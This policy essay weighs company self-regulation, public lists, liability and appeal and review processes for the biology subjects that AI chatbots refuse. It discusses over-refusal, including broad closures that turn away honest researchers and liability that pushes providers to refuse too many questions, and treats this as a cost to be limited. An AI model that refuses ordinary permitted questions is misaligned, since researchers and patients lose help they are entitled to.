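### The case for leaving it to companies

AI companies are the first to see the results of dangerous-capability tests and the questions people actually ask, and they can act quickly. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports Anthropic's statement that its older models could not meaningfully assist dangerous biological research in tests last year, and that newer ones led it to restrict a wide range of dual-use questions. A legislature would have struggled to tighten the rules so soon, or to loosen them again eight weeks after the launch of Claude Fable 5. Fixed lists also go out of date. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*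 warns that lists of regulated genetic sequences are increasingly inadequate now that AI can generate new ones.

An AI company knows only part of what it needs to decide whether to close the subject of pandemic creation. It may have the best estimate of Δp, the added chance that an attempt succeeds. But intelligence agencies know more about N, the number of people who might try, and doctors and researchers know more about B, the benefit lost by closing the subject.

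Companies also judge their own mistakes. OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk for biology in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that fall, although employees had kept finding problematic answers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Outsiders could not check whether its reasons were good. When The New York Times showed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alarming transcripts in April 2026, all three replied that the answers were not detailed enough to let someone cause harm. Google added that its newest models would refuse the more serious questions, as The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports. It is unclear why Google's newest models would need to refuse those questions if the earlier answers were as harmless as the companies claimed.

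### The case for a public list

A pandemic would kill people who never used a chatbot or agreed to any company's terms. They have no influence over a company's decision, but they can vote for a government. A common rule would also work better than separate ones, because people refused by one provider could not go to another. That would raise s more than improving classifiers further. Careful companies would also stop losing customers to careless ones.

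This is the strongest argument about who should have authority, but it doesn't mean officials should write the list in detail. Attackers could learn from a precise public list which knowledge matters most. A list that was updated slowly would be out of date within a few model releases. Experts appointed by a government may also disagree, as they did over Fouchier's paper. And no government represents everyone affected. An American list would restrict the tools that Nigerian researchers use to study Lassa fever, but would not stop anyone from running a downloaded Chinese model.

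A government can avoid some of these problems by setting the standard and leaving others to apply it. It could decide how much help toward creating a pandemic is too much for a public AI tool to give, and require every large provider to meet that limit. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, proposes that government-licensed private auditors enforce biological safeguards. These auditors would bring technical skill that government agencies often lack. But if companies choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will be tempted to compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, so the regulator should assign auditors to companies.

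### The case against closing subjects at all

Some critics object to the closures themselves, whoever chooses them. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* argues that an imagined catastrophe justifies nothing without data and careful study, and that because of Chinese models, any restriction would achieve a delay of less than a year. People who take this view can also point out that restrictions spread, since a provider that has built classifiers for one subject can easily add another. Anthropic's closed areas already include some work on AI development, where safety and the company's commercial interest are hard to separate.

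The history of these restrictions is more mixed than the critics suggest. Anthropic reopened much of elementary biology in August 2026 and more in November, and OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. In the late 1990s, Congress banned sharing bomb instructions, but only in limited circumstances, chiefly where the person sharing them intends or knows of a criminal use. The ban did not grow into a general prohibition on chemistry, but it seemingly wasn't very effective, according to Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. A rule about intent would be even weaker for chatbots, which usually cannot tell what a user intends.

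The demand for data is reasonable up to a point in the case of pandemics. Researchers can run larger trials of uplift, and providers should reopen subjects when those trials find little. But nobody can measure how often AI causes pandemics without waiting for some to happen. Even a short delay is also useful if governments use the time to strengthen defenses. The censorship argument is most persuasive against broad closures, such as a tool refusing to explain natural selection, and much weaker against a tool refusing to help someone make a virus more contagious.

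### The case for liability

A company that had to pay for the harm its answers caused would have a reason to weigh risks and benefits carefully, and nobody would need to write a list of closed subjects. The company could close a subject, vet its users or improve its classifier, whichever reduced the harm most cheaply. A House Democrat proposed a bill in October 2026 to make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, does not give private citizens a right to sue.

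Liability works well for moderate, frequent harms such as fraud, but poorly for pandemics, because no company could pay for one. In the earlier virology example, closure prevented 0.0005 pandemics a year, each costing $10 trillion, for an average saving of $5 billion a year. If the provider would go bankrupt after paying $500 billion, closure would save it only $250 million a year in expected damages. If closure also cost the provider $300 million a year in lost profit, the provider would make more money by leaving the subject open, although the world would lose far more than it gained.

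A court would also have to establish that a chatbot's answer had contributed to the outbreak, perhaps after the provider had deleted the conversation. And liability covers only some of the harm. Relatives of people who died in an attack could sue, but a patient whose treatment came late because a chatbot refused a researcher's question probably could not. When a company can afford the damages, this difference pushes it to refuse too many questions.

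Compulsory insurance would help a little. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and share the cost of a major accident across the industry, but the law caps the total well below what a pandemic would cost. Another option, which SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes, is to give some legal protection to developers that submit models to independent biological testing and fix the risks it identifies. The protection should lapse if a developer conceals or ignores a result. Senators have also discussed a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask companies to prove they were taking reasonable precautions. For pandemics, this is better than ordinary liability because the government could act before anyone was hurt.

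### Scope, appeal, review and an end date

Public bodies have a better claim than companies to decide which subjects are closed, but companies are better placed to apply those decisions. People who lose access to a subject need to know what has been closed, be able to contest it, and have some assurance that the subject will be reopened once the reasons for closing it no longer hold.

Providers should publish what each closure covers in enough detail for researchers to predict whether it will affect their projects, without giving attackers a guide. Anthropic comes fairly close. It names its closed areas, describes the main fields within biology and tells users when a weaker model has taken over. OpenAI publishes its risk thresholds and general policies, but it tends to withhold details within an answer, so users may find it harder to tell what is missing. SB 53 requires companies to disclose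 any generally applicable restrictions on a new model's use, and lets them redact material to protect public safety if they explain why.

Appeals should go to someone who did not make the original decision, preferably a biologist from outside the company. The workload looks manageable. At a false-positive rate of 0.15%, a million biology requests produce about 1,500 mistaken blocks, and if one blocked user in a hundred appealed, the reviewer would hear 15 cases. A successful appeal should change the rule for everyone who asks similar questions, and appeals during an outbreak should be decided within hours. No major provider appears to offer such a process. Users can complain, suspended account holders can ask the company to reconsider, and some professionals can apply for trusted access, but in each case the company that closed the subject also decides the outcome. SB 53 requires only a way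 to contact the developer.

Outside review is partial. Anthropic consulted external experts on its revised biology rules, and government institutes and private groups test some models. But companies often define the scope of these tests themselves and have no general obligation to act on the findings, as SecureBio points out. The tests also focus on what a model can do. A full review would also examine the decision to close a subject, including how many honest users it turns away and whether attackers can get the same answers elsewhere.

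The provider should also set a date for reconsidering each closure. In the United States, ordinary classified documents carry a date or event for their release, while atomic data stays restricted until someone decides otherwise. Closed subjects should follow the rule for ordinary documents. Since open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by three months to a year, a review every six months would be sensible, with an earlier one if an open model catches up or an outbreak begins. If the provider cannot show at the review that closure still prevents more harm than it causes, it should reopen the subject. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, but not to justify each closed subject again. Anthropic loosened its biology limits on a schedule of its own choosing, and no provider appears to have committed to a date on which a closure will lapse unless someone renews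 it.
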